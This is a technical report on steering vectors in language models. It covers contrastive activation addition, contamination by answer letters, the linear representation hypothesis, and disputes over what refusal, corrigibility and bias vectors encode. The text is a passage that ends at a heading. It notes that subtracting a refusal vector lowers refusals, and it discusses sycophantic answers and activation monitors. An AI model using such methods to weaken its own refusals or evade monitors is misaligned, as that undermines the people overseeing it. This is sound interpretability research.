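# What steering vectors show about how language models represent safety and bias

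## How a steering vector is made and used

A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes what a language model writes when researchers add it to the model's internal state as the model runs. For example, adding one such vector makes a chatbot refuse more requests, and subtracting it makes the chatbot refuse fewer. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, so the effect ends when researchers stop applying the vector.

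The technique took its present form in 2023, and researchers also use it to study models. They compute the vector from examples of a behaviour, so it may reveal something about how the model represents that behaviour. They have made vectors for refusal, harmfulness, stereotypes, race and gender, but disagree about what some of these vectors contain. Much of the disagreement comes from seemingly minor details of how the vectors are made, such as which answer to a quiz question is labelled A.

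### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in this report are transformers, the design behind nearly all current chatbots. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, usually citing *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

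Each layer has two main parts. The first is the attention mechanism, a set of attention heads that work in parallel to carry information from one token position to another. The second is a network that then processes each position separately. Because of attention, the vector at the end of a question can hold information about the whole question.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position for a given text. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 1,600 numbers. They can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, where a vector is an arrow with a direction and a length. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space.

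Adding a steering vector can affect a model because later layers read from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that models write features (properties of the text that the model represents internally) into small parts of this stream, from which later layers read them. When a researcher adds a vector at layer 13, layer 14 processes it just as it processes the output of the layers before it.

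### Contrastive activation addition

The standard method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023). The conference version is cited as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) because Nina Panickssery was then publishing as Nina Rimsky. The researchers tested CAA on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, a family of open models from Meta.

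CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or change by humans, one question asks whether the model consents to being modified to speak in more slang, and the options are to consent (A) or decline (B). CAA turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ in a single token. One is the full question followed by the letter of the corrigible answer, and the other is the same question followed by the other letter.

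They run the model on both texts and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. Then they subtract and average:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [ h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻) ]

Here N is the number of pairs, pᵢ is the i-th question, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are the letters of the answers with and without the behaviour, and h is the activation at the answer letter. Each question contributes one activation with the behaviour and one without, so the average of the differences equals the difference of the two averages. This is why such a vector is usually called a difference in means.

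It makes sense to look for corrigibility at the answer letter, such as A, because attention has by then carried information about the question and both options to that position, and the letter determines which option the model has supposedly chosen. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting the model continue after the letter. It typically justified the answer it had been given. After a sycophantic choice, for instance, it gave reasons for agreeing with the user, even where it would normally have disagreed.

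The sets ranged from 290 pairs for corrigibility, through 408 for refusal, to 1,000 each for sycophancy and hallucination. Most of the questions came from a human-written collection by the AI company Anthropic, but the researchers had GPT-4 write new ones for refusal and hallucination. In one refusal item, a user asks how to plagiarise an essay without being caught, and the two possible answers are a trick for doing so and a refusal.

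The researcher must still choose the layer and strength at which to apply the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer on 50 questions held out from the construction set, and found the largest effects at or near layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They also rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common length so that strengths were comparable. They then multiplied the vector by a steering coefficient, which sets the strength, and added it at every token position after the user's prompt. A negative coefficient steers in the opposite direction. They kept the coefficients small because larger ones degraded the text. Computing one vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

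### Why the answer letters have to balance

Within a pair, the subtraction cancels the wording of the question but not the answer letter, because one text ends in A and the other in B. Panickssery and colleagues reason that everything except the answer option cancels, since only that varies, but their own plots show the letter's effect. When they compressed the activations to two dimensions, the points always separated by letter, which they call letter clustering. Separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way up the layers. For refusal in the smaller model, it was absent at layer 9 and clear at layer 10.

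Suppose, for illustration, that activations had three coordinates. The first carries the behaviour, the second the topic of the question, and the third the answer letter, with 1 for A and −1 for B. Two questions might then give these values:

| Contrast pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is answer A | (5, 1, 1) | (3, 1, −1) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Behaviour is answer B | (5, 4, −1) | (3, 4, 1) | (2, 0, −2) |

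The topic cancels in each difference because both texts in a pair share it. The letter remains, but with opposite signs in the two differences, so averaging (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2) gives (2, 0, 0), which contains only the behaviour. If A had been the behavioural answer in both questions, the average would have been (2, 0, 2), with as much letter in it as behaviour. If A were the behavioural answer in three questions out of four, the average would be (2, 0, 1). Adding more pairs with the same imbalance reduces random noise but does not remove the letter component.

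In a real model, the letter may shift the activation by different amounts in different questions, so balancing the letters cancels their effect only approximately. Panickssery and colleagues report that they randomised the letters in their tests of general knowledge, but do not say whether they did so in the pairs they used to build the vectors.

The letter is also the easiest accompanying difference to deal with, since the experimenter put it there and knows about it. The slang question contains another, because its corrigible option begins with "Yes" and the other with "No". If most questions in a set share that pattern, the average keeps a component for agreement as well as one for corrigibility, and shuffling the letters does not remove it. Removing it would require questions in which the corrigible answer is to refuse something.

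### Precursors and variants

Three methods similar to CAA appeared in 2023. Activation Addition, described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), takes the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it at only some positions of the text. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) mostly replaces the average of the differences with their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifts the outputs of a few attention heads, chosen because a simple classifier could use their activations to tell true answers from false ones.

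In the toy example, a single pair gives (2, 0, 2) or (2, 0, −2), which still includes the letter because there is no second pair to cancel it. Principal components have a different problem. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the direction of greatest variation need not be the direction of the behaviour. The two differences in the table have the same behaviour component and vary only in the letter, so a principal component computed from them would capture only the letter. Zou and colleagues reduce this risk when they study a function such as lying by flipping the sign of every other difference. This makes the behaviour vary too, though the method still picks out whatever varies most.

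Im and Li also prove that, if the same vector must be added to every activation without the behaviour, the mean of the differences minimises the average squared distance between each resulting activation and its partner with the behaviour. Because the proof needs no assumption about how the model represents anything, it doesn't guarantee that the vector excludes other features that accompany the behaviour. In the unbalanced case, for example, the optimal vector is still (2, 0, 2).

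*Selective Steering* (2026) calls the difference in means the most established way to construct a steering vector and claims that it points in the direction that best separates the two groups. That direction maximizes the distance between the groups' averages, but it may not separate the groups best, because each group also has a spread. If both groups are long and thin and lie at a slant to the line joining their centres, they can overlap along that line and separate cleanly along another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this point and uses two standard classifiers to compute alternative directions. Adding the CAA vector still moved the negative activations onto the positive ones along the classifiers' directions, so a direction can be good for moving activations even if it isn't the best one for telling them apart.

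Researchers have since developed more steering methods. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort steering methods into those that take differences between activations, those that find a vector by optimisation, and those that pick directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few such directions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists CAA alongside newer methods that rotate an activation instead of shifting it, or that adapt the strength to the input. Most studies of how models represent safety and bias still use a difference in means, partly because it is easy to see what went into it.

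### Four operations

Researchers use a vector v for four operations. The formulas are simplest with the unit vector u = v/‖v‖, which has the same direction as v and length 1. The dot product h·u multiplies h and u entry by entry and sums the results. In the balanced example, v is (2, 0, 0) and u is (1, 0, 0). The table shows each operation applied to two new activations, one at the level of the examples without the behaviour and one at the level of those with it.

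| Operation | Formula | Applied to (3, 2, 1) | Applied to (5, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | h·u | 3 | 5 |
| Addition, with coefficient α = 1 | h + αv | (5, 2, 1) | (7, 2, 1) |
| Ablation | h − (h·u)u | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Affine edit, with reference value b = 4 | h − (h·u)u + bu | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) |

Projection measures, as a single number, how far an activation extends along the vector's direction, without changing the model. This measurement is only as accurate as the vector. With the unbalanced vector (2, 0, 2), for example, the activations (3, 2, 1) and (3, 2, −1) have projections of about 2.8 and about 1.4, although both contain the same amount of the behaviour.

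Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so a vector that takes (3, 2, 1) to the typical level of the behaviour pushes (5, 2, 1), which was already there, well past it. The model's behaviour after steering therefore still depends on how strongly the prompt had already triggered the behaviour, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) count among the main limitations of CAA in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*.

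Ablation removes that dependence, since it sets every activation's component along u to zero. But zero may be a value that the model never produces. In the example, the activations lie at 3 without the behaviour and at 5 with it, so zero matches neither case. Marshall and colleagues argue that this is normal. They write that most behaviours are typically present to some degree, and that typical activations often lie far from the origin. In one of their test models, ablation led to gibberish, while an edit with a better reference value kept the text coherent.

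The affine edit makes that correction by removing the component along u and then adding back a chosen amount b. Marshall and colleagues take b from the average activation without the behaviour, which would be 3 here, and then add a multiple of v if they want the behaviour back. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) wanted hiring decisions to ignore race and gender, so they set b halfway between the averages of the two groups, which is the 4 in the table. The midpoint makes sense for a demographic attribute because neither group is the absence of the other, so there is no reason to treat either average as neutral. Ablation is the special case in which b is zero.

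### Two questions about "understanding a feature"

Papers on steering often say that a vector sheds light on how a model represents a concept. This phrase conflates whether researchers have found the feature that the model uses with whether the model itself distinguishes the concept from things that merely accompany it. Evidence on one question may not help answer the other.

Zou and colleagues describe four increasingly strong tests of whether researchers have found the feature. Correlation means that the projection rises and falls with the concept. Manipulation means that adding or subtracting the vector changes the behaviour. Termination means that removing the direction impairs the behaviour, which suggests that the model needs it. In a recovery experiment, researchers remove the concept completely, put only the direction back and see whether the behaviour returns. Success on all four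 would be strong evidence that the direction plays a causal role in the model. Manipulation alone leaves much unexplained, even when its effect is large. Li and colleagues roughly doubled the share of truthful answers from one model on a benchmark, but expressly made no claim to understand mechanistically what their intervention did to the model's representations. Ostermann and colleagues likewise warn that changing a behaviour does not show that researchers have captured the reasoning behind it.

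Improving a steering vector does not change whether the model itself draws the distinction. Suppose a chatbot refuses every request that contains violent words. Researchers might find the exact direction that encodes violent wording, and show that refusals stop when they remove it and return when they restore it. They would have found the feature that the model uses, but the model would still fail to distinguish a request to kill a person from a request to kill a frozen computer program. It is equally possible for the model to draw a distinction that the researcher misses. In the three-coordinate example, the model keeps behaviour and answer letter perfectly separate, but a researcher with unbalanced pairs mixes them up.

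These two failures need different remedies. Better contrast pairs help when the researcher has confused the concept with a feature that often accompanies it. If the model itself has only one coordinate for both, no choice of pairs will separate them, and only a change to the model would. Telling the two cases apart requires texts that contain one without the other, such as a harmless request that uses violent words.

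An experiment by Karvonen and Marks shows how hard this is to settle. They computed a race direction from synthetic texts that signalled race through names and explicit statements. They then applied the affine edit to résumés that lacked those signals but mentioned membership of a college's alumni network. Some of the colleges were historically Black and others predominantly white, and the edit reduced the bias that these affiliations had caused. This suggests that the direction does more than detect names, and that names and colleges affect the models' decisions partly through it. It is less clear whether the direction represents race alone, because a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they cannot isolate race as the only thing the models inferred from the college.

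## What a difference in means can identify, in theory

Researchers can compute a difference in means for any two sets of texts, even random ones, so getting a vector is no evidence that the model has a matching concept. Interpreting the vector requires assumptions about how the model builds up its activations and how the two sets of texts differ.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The central assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In a July 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah broke it into two claims. The first is that features combine by addition, with each feature that is present adding its vector to the activation. Informal feedback, for example, would add one vector for feedback and another for informality. The second is that a vector's length encodes the feature's intensity, or perhaps the model's confidence. A clear reference to Monday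 would add a long Monday vector, and an ambiguous one would add a shorter vector in the same direction.

A difference in means always gives a single direction, so it can't fully capture a feature that needs more than one dimension. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which takes two dimensions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) counts the ring as compatible with linearity, although no single direction can represent all of it. A difference in means between texts about Mondays and texts about Thursdays would give only the line between those two points on the ring.

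"Linear representation" also has at least three meanings, according to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). It can mean that pairs of words differ by parallel vectors, so that the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the one from "man" to "woman". It can mean that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can detect the concept. Or it can mean that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else, as users of steering vectors hope.

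Park and colleagues proved that these meanings fit together at the end of a model, where it turns its final vector into word probabilities, provided that the concept can vary independently of others. They then tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 27 concepts, such as male versus female and English versus French. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up much better than those between random words. After the words "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word. The vector did not affect capitalisation, since "King" became no more likely relative to "king".

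This result depends on examples that differ only in the target concept. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on maleness. They avoid this problem by building their vectors from pairs of words that meet the condition. They add that pairs of whole prompts that meet it are difficult to find. Contrastive activation addition uses whole prompts.

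### Angles depend on the choice of inner product

If two concepts correspond to two directions, the cosine similarity of the directions does not necessarily measure how related the concepts are. Cosine similarity is calculated from the dot product, which is one of many possible inner products, the rules that assign lengths and angles to vectors. Park and colleagues show that training gives no reason to prefer the dot product over the others.

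The argument uses the formula for the next word. A model assigns the word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ), where λ is the final vector for the text so far and γ is a vector that the model stores for y. The probabilities therefore depend on the vectors only through the products λ·γ. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every text vector by 3. The products stay the same, so the model's output does too. But two directions between words, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. Training scores a model only on its probabilities, so both versions get the same score.

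To get meaningful angles, Park and colleagues choose a different inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. They estimate it from the spread of word vectors across the whole vocabulary. Under this inner product, most pairs of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, while related ones, such as different language pairs, were not. A later critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where it should not, so it is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately. Chance would also produce near-perpendicularity under the ordinary dot product, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

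Park and colleagues do not cover the middle layers, where researchers usually steer. Yao and colleagues show that whether angles between vectors are meaningful in those layers depends on where the vectors are read. An attention head compares vectors called queries with vectors called keys. Stretching the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys to match changes the angles between queries but not the model's behaviour, so those angles don't describe what the model does. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is no reason to dismiss cosines between steering vectors, but no theorem guarantees that those cosines track similarity of meaning.

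Computing a difference in means and adding it to activations require only addition and subtraction, so if all activations were rewritten in new coordinates, the vector would change with them and adding it would have the same effect. Projection, ablation and the affine edit all use a dot product, so their effects depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues give the example of a refusal study in which Arditi and colleagues add a difference in means to the activations in one experiment, project the same direction out in another, and treat both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both operations are legitimate, but they rest on different assumptions, so successfully steering a model by adding a vector does not by itself show that ablating the vector's direction removes the right thing.

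### What the difference contains

Suppose that the hypothesis holds and features do add up. The activation for a text x is then

h(x) = m + c(x)·a + Σⱼ nⱼ(x)·bⱼ + ε(x)

Here m is a constant, a is the direction of the concept under study, and c(x) is the strength of that concept in the text. The terms nⱼ(x)·bⱼ stand for nuisances, which are all the other features the text may have, such as its topic, its length or its answer letter. The last term, ε(x), is noise. Averaging over the examples with the concept (+) and without it (−), and subtracting, gives

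v = (c̄⁺ − c̄⁻)·a + Σⱼ (n̄ⱼ⁺ − n̄ⱼ⁻)·bⱼ + (ε̄⁺ − ε̄⁻)

where a bar marks an average. The constant has gone. The noise shrinks as the number of examples grows, in proportion to one over its square root. A nuisance cancels if it is equally strong on average in both sets, even if it varies a great deal within each set. If it is stronger in one set, it stays in the vector however many examples the researcher adds.

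In the three-coordinate example, the behaviour and answer-letter coordinates each differ by 2 within a pair. The cosine between the vector and the behaviour direction measures how far an uneven split of the letters turns the vector away from that direction.

| Share of pairs in which A shows the behaviour | Difference in means | Cosine with the pure behaviour direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (2, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
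| 75% | (2, 0, 1) | 0.89 |
| 100% | (2, 0, 2) | 0.71 |

Assigning the letters by coin toss does not guarantee an even split. The leftover letter component would typically be about 14% of the behaviour component with 50 pairs, and about 6% with the 290 pairs that Panickssery and colleagues had for corrigibility. This leftover behaves like noise and shrinks as the number of pairs grows. A researcher can also remove it by using every question twice, with the options swapped.

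The distortion depends on the length of the nuisance vector as well as on the imbalance. If the letter moved activations by 20 instead of 2, a split of 55 to 45 would be enough for the letter to contribute as much to the result as the behaviour does. This could matter in practice, because Panickssery and colleagues found that activations cluster by letter.

Many studies compare two unrelated collections, such as harmful and harmless requests, instead of matched pairs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats this comparison as a standard case of the method. Without matching, other differences between the collections don't cancel automatically. If the harmful requests are longer or mention weapons more often, the vector includes length and weapons too. Researchers can balance such features only if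 they think of them. In experiments on personas, such as a narcissistic one, Bigelow and colleagues used yes-or-no questions in which "yes" fitted the persona exactly half the time, so answering "yes" did not in itself distinguish the persona from its opposite.

Balancing cannot separate a concept from a nuisance if the two always occur together and at the same strength. The activations then contain only the sum of their vectors, a + b, and every way of dividing that sum into two vectors fits the data equally well.

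The formula also assumes that the concept shifts every activation in the same direction. Suppose that refusing a question about drugs shifts the activation by (2, 0, 0) and refusing one about hacking shifts it by (0, 2, 0). The difference in means is then (1, 1, 0), which matches neither shift. Adding this vector may still increase refusals on both topics, so it could be mistaken for a general refusal feature that the model doesn't have.

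### Different vectors with the same effect

Researchers usually check a vector by adding it and looking at what the model writes. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that this check cannot single out one vector. A model computes the probability of each possible next token from scores called logits. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Small changes along a direction z have almost no effect on the logits if Jz = 0, that is, if z is in the null space of J. Adding any multiple of z to v leaves Jv the same, so all the resulting vectors change the output in the same way. Researchers who see only the output cannot tell which of these vectors the model uses.

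The algebra is sound, but applying it requires directions that later layers ignore for every prompt. J differs from prompt to prompt, and its null space may too. For example, the Llama and Qwen models rescale each vector to a standard size at the last layer, so lengthening a vector slightly along its own direction has almost no effect, but that direction is different for every text. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs for all prompts, but their proof takes a direction from the null space of J as though J were the same for every prompt. The proof also requires J to have a null space. J has about as many rows as the vocabulary has tokens, usually tens of thousands, and only a few thousand columns, so its shape does not guarantee one.

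Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 in Llama, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and 116 to 139 in Qwen, for which they give 2,048. They conclude that later layers ignore roughly 94% of the space in Llama and 86% in Qwen, but these percentages don't follow from the counts, since 57 out of 4,096 would leave 98.6%. They also measured the covariance of the activations, which shows where activations vary, and not J, which shows what later layers respond to, and they acknowledge that they have not proved a link between the two spaces. A direction can be constant across 200 prompts and still have a large effect when someone changes it. And because 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, this method would find no noticeable variation in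 at least 95% of Llama's space, whatever the model was like.

Their main experiment is more direct. They computed steering vectors for five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) from 50 contrast pairs each. They then added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and had classifiers score the resulting texts. On average, the scores with and without the addition differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below 0.2, the conventional cutoff for a negligible difference. However, the added vectors had length 1. Adding one to a steering vector of length 10, for example, turns it by less than six degrees, so one would expect little change even if every direction affected later layers. In a further test on different kinds of prompts, some differences reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these to noisier classifiers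 for truthfulness and agreeableness, but this is doubtful because the measure already divides by the spread of the scores.

Another test scaled the perpendicular vector to the same length as the steering vector and measured how far adding it moved the logits. If later layers ignored the perpendicular vector, the logits would not change.

| Trait | Qwen: steering vector | Qwen: adding the perpendicular | Llama: steering vector | Llama: adding the perpendicular |
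|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

In Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector did, and in Llama 54% to 84%. These distances may overstate the change in the text, since raising all logits equally does not change the probabilities. Even so, the models do not appear to ignore the perpendicular directions.

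Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from the same test, because adding a perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. But simple geometry predicts a ratio below 1. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L. Replacing the steering vector removes it and adds a nearly perpendicular one, which moves the activation by about 1.41 × L. If the logits moved in proportion, the ratio would be 0.71, and in Qwen it lies between 0.67 and 0.73 for every trait. Llama's ratios are lower, which could reflect a real difference between directions.

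For sentiment in Llama, two methods of computing a steering vector, the difference in means and the first principal component, gave vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54. Yet the texts they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Very different vectors may have the same effect, or neither vector may have changed sentiment much at the strength used. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not include the unsteered model. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour in general, but that does not establish that these two did. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the cosine could as well have been +0.54. If the component had a sizeable effect on sentiment, flipping its sign should roughly reverse that effect, and the two vectors would no longer produce such similar texts.

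A weaker version of the argument avoids these problems and needs no null space. A behavioural test usually reduces a model's output to one number, such as the share of requests it refuses. For small changes, adding v alters this number by an amount proportional to g·v, where g is a vector that measures how strongly the number responds to each coordinate, averaged over the test prompts. All vectors with the same g·v get the same score, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions they form a set of 4,095 dimensions. In the three-coordinate example, if the score depends only on the first coordinate, then (2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 2) all get the same score, so the test cannot distinguish the clean vector from those contaminated by the answer letter. The test can miss even large differences between vectors, and experiments on refusal have indeed found whole cones of directions that control it.

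A model, a layer and a set of texts determine the difference in means exactly, but the measured behaviour doesn't show which part of that vector produces the effect. Measuring more outputs narrows this down. For example, a test that also recorded which letter the model prefers would distinguish the three vectors above if the letter coordinate influenced that preference.

### One direction, four tasks

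Both the derivation and the argument about g assume that adding a direction has the same kind of effect at every length. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives two counterexamples. In the first, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. The task the model performs depends only on the length at which Hewitt adds the vector, which contradicts the claim that length encodes intensity. In the second, two vectors each steer for a task of their own, but their sum steers for a third task unrelated to either. This contradicts the claim that features combine by addition.

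A network with thresholds could behave like this. Suppose one unit in a later layer switches on when the activation extends more than 5 along some direction, and another switches on above 10 and cancels the first. A push of length 7 then triggers only the first unit's behaviour, and a push of length 12 triggers only the second's. Similarly, the sum of two vectors can cross a threshold that neither crosses alone. Transformers contain many units with soft thresholds of this kind, and an optimiser can search for vectors that exploit them.

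Hewitt found the vectors by optimisation, adjusting them step by step until the model produced the desired responses. One objection is that such vectors may push the model into states that no ordinary text produces, where its reactions would reveal little about the features it normally uses to process and generate text. A difference in means is at least computed from the model's activations on real texts.

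Hewitt replies that the distinction has no clear basis. Optimised vectors steer better than differences in means and degrade the text less. Hewitt adds that averages of activations are also "odd, unnatural objects" in high-dimensional spaces. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

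The point about quality concerns control more than interpretation, since a vector can steer a model well without matching anything the model uses on its own. The point about averages is harder to dismiss. If the days of the week lie on a ring, their average lies in the middle, where there is no day. Similarly, a steered activation can combine features that never occur together in text, even when the vector is a difference in means. Using only naturally occurring lengths might rule out some of Hewitt's cases, but it would not guarantee that the model responds linearly.

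Researchers can test whether the response to steering is linear for particular concepts. Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using contrastive activation addition. Their formula treats steering as a shift in the log odds of the persona that is proportional to the steering coefficient, and includes a term for examples of the persona in the prompt. The fitted formula predicted the probabilities of persona-matching answers at strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. That is good evidence that the vector's length encodes the persona's intensity for those five personas within the range tested.

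Their model also explains why a sudden change in behaviour can be consistent with linearity. If the log odds rise steadily from −4 to −2 to 0 to 2, the probability goes from 2% to 12% to 50% to 88%. The probability changes fastest near 50%, even though the log odds grow at a constant rate. Hewitt's first result is a different kind of change, because a longer vector produces another task instead of more of the same one.

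Hewitt cites a 2024 LessWrong post by Smith that distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. Hewitt accepts that the counterexamples don't refute the weak version. A study of refusal or gender therefore has to establish linearity for its own vector, at the strengths it uses and in combination with any other vectors it adds. Hewitt also points to earlier work in which steering for several concepts at once was hard to do reliably, so addition can also fail for vectors that weren't built to make it fail.

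### When a direction counts as a representation

In machine learning, the word "represent" often means very little, since researchers call any internal state of a network a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) uses three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science to define a sense strong enough to explain what models do. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if they can, at least in principle, misrepresent it. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

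In one of Harding's examples of gender bias, a user tells GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that "the doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asks who was unwell. The model answers "the patient", but when "she" is changed to "he", it answers "the doctor". A natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. For that to be true, something in the activations must carry information about the doctor's gender, and the model must use it to decide whom the pronoun refers to. It must also make sense to say that the activations misrepresent the doctor's gender if the doctor is a woman.

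Projection can test whether activations carry information about a property such as gender, by checking whether projections onto a gender direction differ between texts about men and texts about women. However, a direction mixed with a nuisance may pass this test because of the nuisance. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Harding's version removes the information about the property, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Ablating a contaminated vector changes more than the property. In the three-coordinate example, removing the direction (2, 0, 2) also changes the answer letter, so a drop in performance might have nothing to do with the behaviour.

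The four tests that Zou and colleagues describe, from correlation to recovery, also concern information and use. Harding adds the possibility of error because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a small network that judges whether pairs of items match, such as two faces with the same expression. One part of the network normally tracks whether two inputs are the same. For some inputs that differ, it takes the value for "same", and the network outputs the wrong label. Saying that this part misrepresents the inputs helps explain the mistake.

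*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's for information and use but drops the requirement that a representation be capable of misrepresenting, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. On this view, a direction that carries information about gender and affects the model's answers counts as a representation, even if no one can say what it would mean for the direction to be wrong.

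The criterion is still useful for steering vectors because applying it requires researchers to specify what a direction represents. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program, and its activation lies far along a supposed harmfulness direction. If the direction represents harmfulness, the activation misrepresents the request as harmful, and that error explains the refusal. If the direction represents violent wording, the activation is accurate, and the fault lies in later layers that produce a refusal in response to such wording. The activation and the refusal are the same in both cases. Harmful requests in mild language can help distinguish them, because these requests should still have a high projection on a harmfulness direction but not on a direction for violent wording.

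## Reading activations along a vector

Researchers can also use a steering vector to measure a model without steering it, by projecting the model's activations onto the vector. The result is a number, so researchers have to infer its meaning from the examples used to build the vector, whereas some other tools translate activations into words.

### Refusal and short-sightedness in Llama 2

In the plots by Panickssery and colleagues, the points separate by behaviour even though refusing is sometimes answer A and sometimes answer B. They can do so only if the model has connected the letter to the option it stands for. The abrupt change between layers 9 and 10 is weaker evidence, because the plots show only the two directions along which the activations vary most. Refusal could already have had its own direction at layer 9, with too little variation to appear.

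Panickssery and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation at each token of the model's answers. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a friend's Instagram account, and the model refused. Similarity to the refusal vector was positive at the phrases "I cannot help" and "I strongly advise against" and negative at the words describing the hack. Another example used a vector for myopic reward, meaning a preference for smaller but earlier rewards. A user offered a small cake now or a larger one later, and the model chose the larger one. Similarity was negative at the words about having cake later and positive at "just a small one now".

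These vectors give sensible readings in ordinary prose even though they came from single answer letters. But the model mentioned the small cake only to reject it, so the positive reading reflects the option the words describe, not the choice the model made. A monitor that raised an alarm at any positive token would wrongly flag this answer as short-sighted. The evidence is also informal, since Panickssery and colleagues judged by intuition whether the readings fitted the words.

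Comparing vectors is another way to study a model without changing it. Vectors for the same behaviour were more similar when they came from nearby layers, and in the second half of the model the similarity fell more slowly as the layers got further apart. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the representation of an abstract concept changes little once the model has extracted the information it needs. However, some of this similarity follows from the architecture. If each layer adds little to the residual stream, vectors from neighbouring layers will be similar whatever they encode.

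They also compared the chat model with the base model, which Meta had trained only to predict text. The cosine between the two models' vectors fell from earlier to later layers, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. They infer that the training that turned the base model into a chatbot changed representations less in these layers than in others. This range includes layer 13, where steering worked best. But the similarity could come from the answer letters rather than the behaviours. If the letters were unbalanced, both vectors would contain the same letter component, which would raise the cosine.

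### Truth directions

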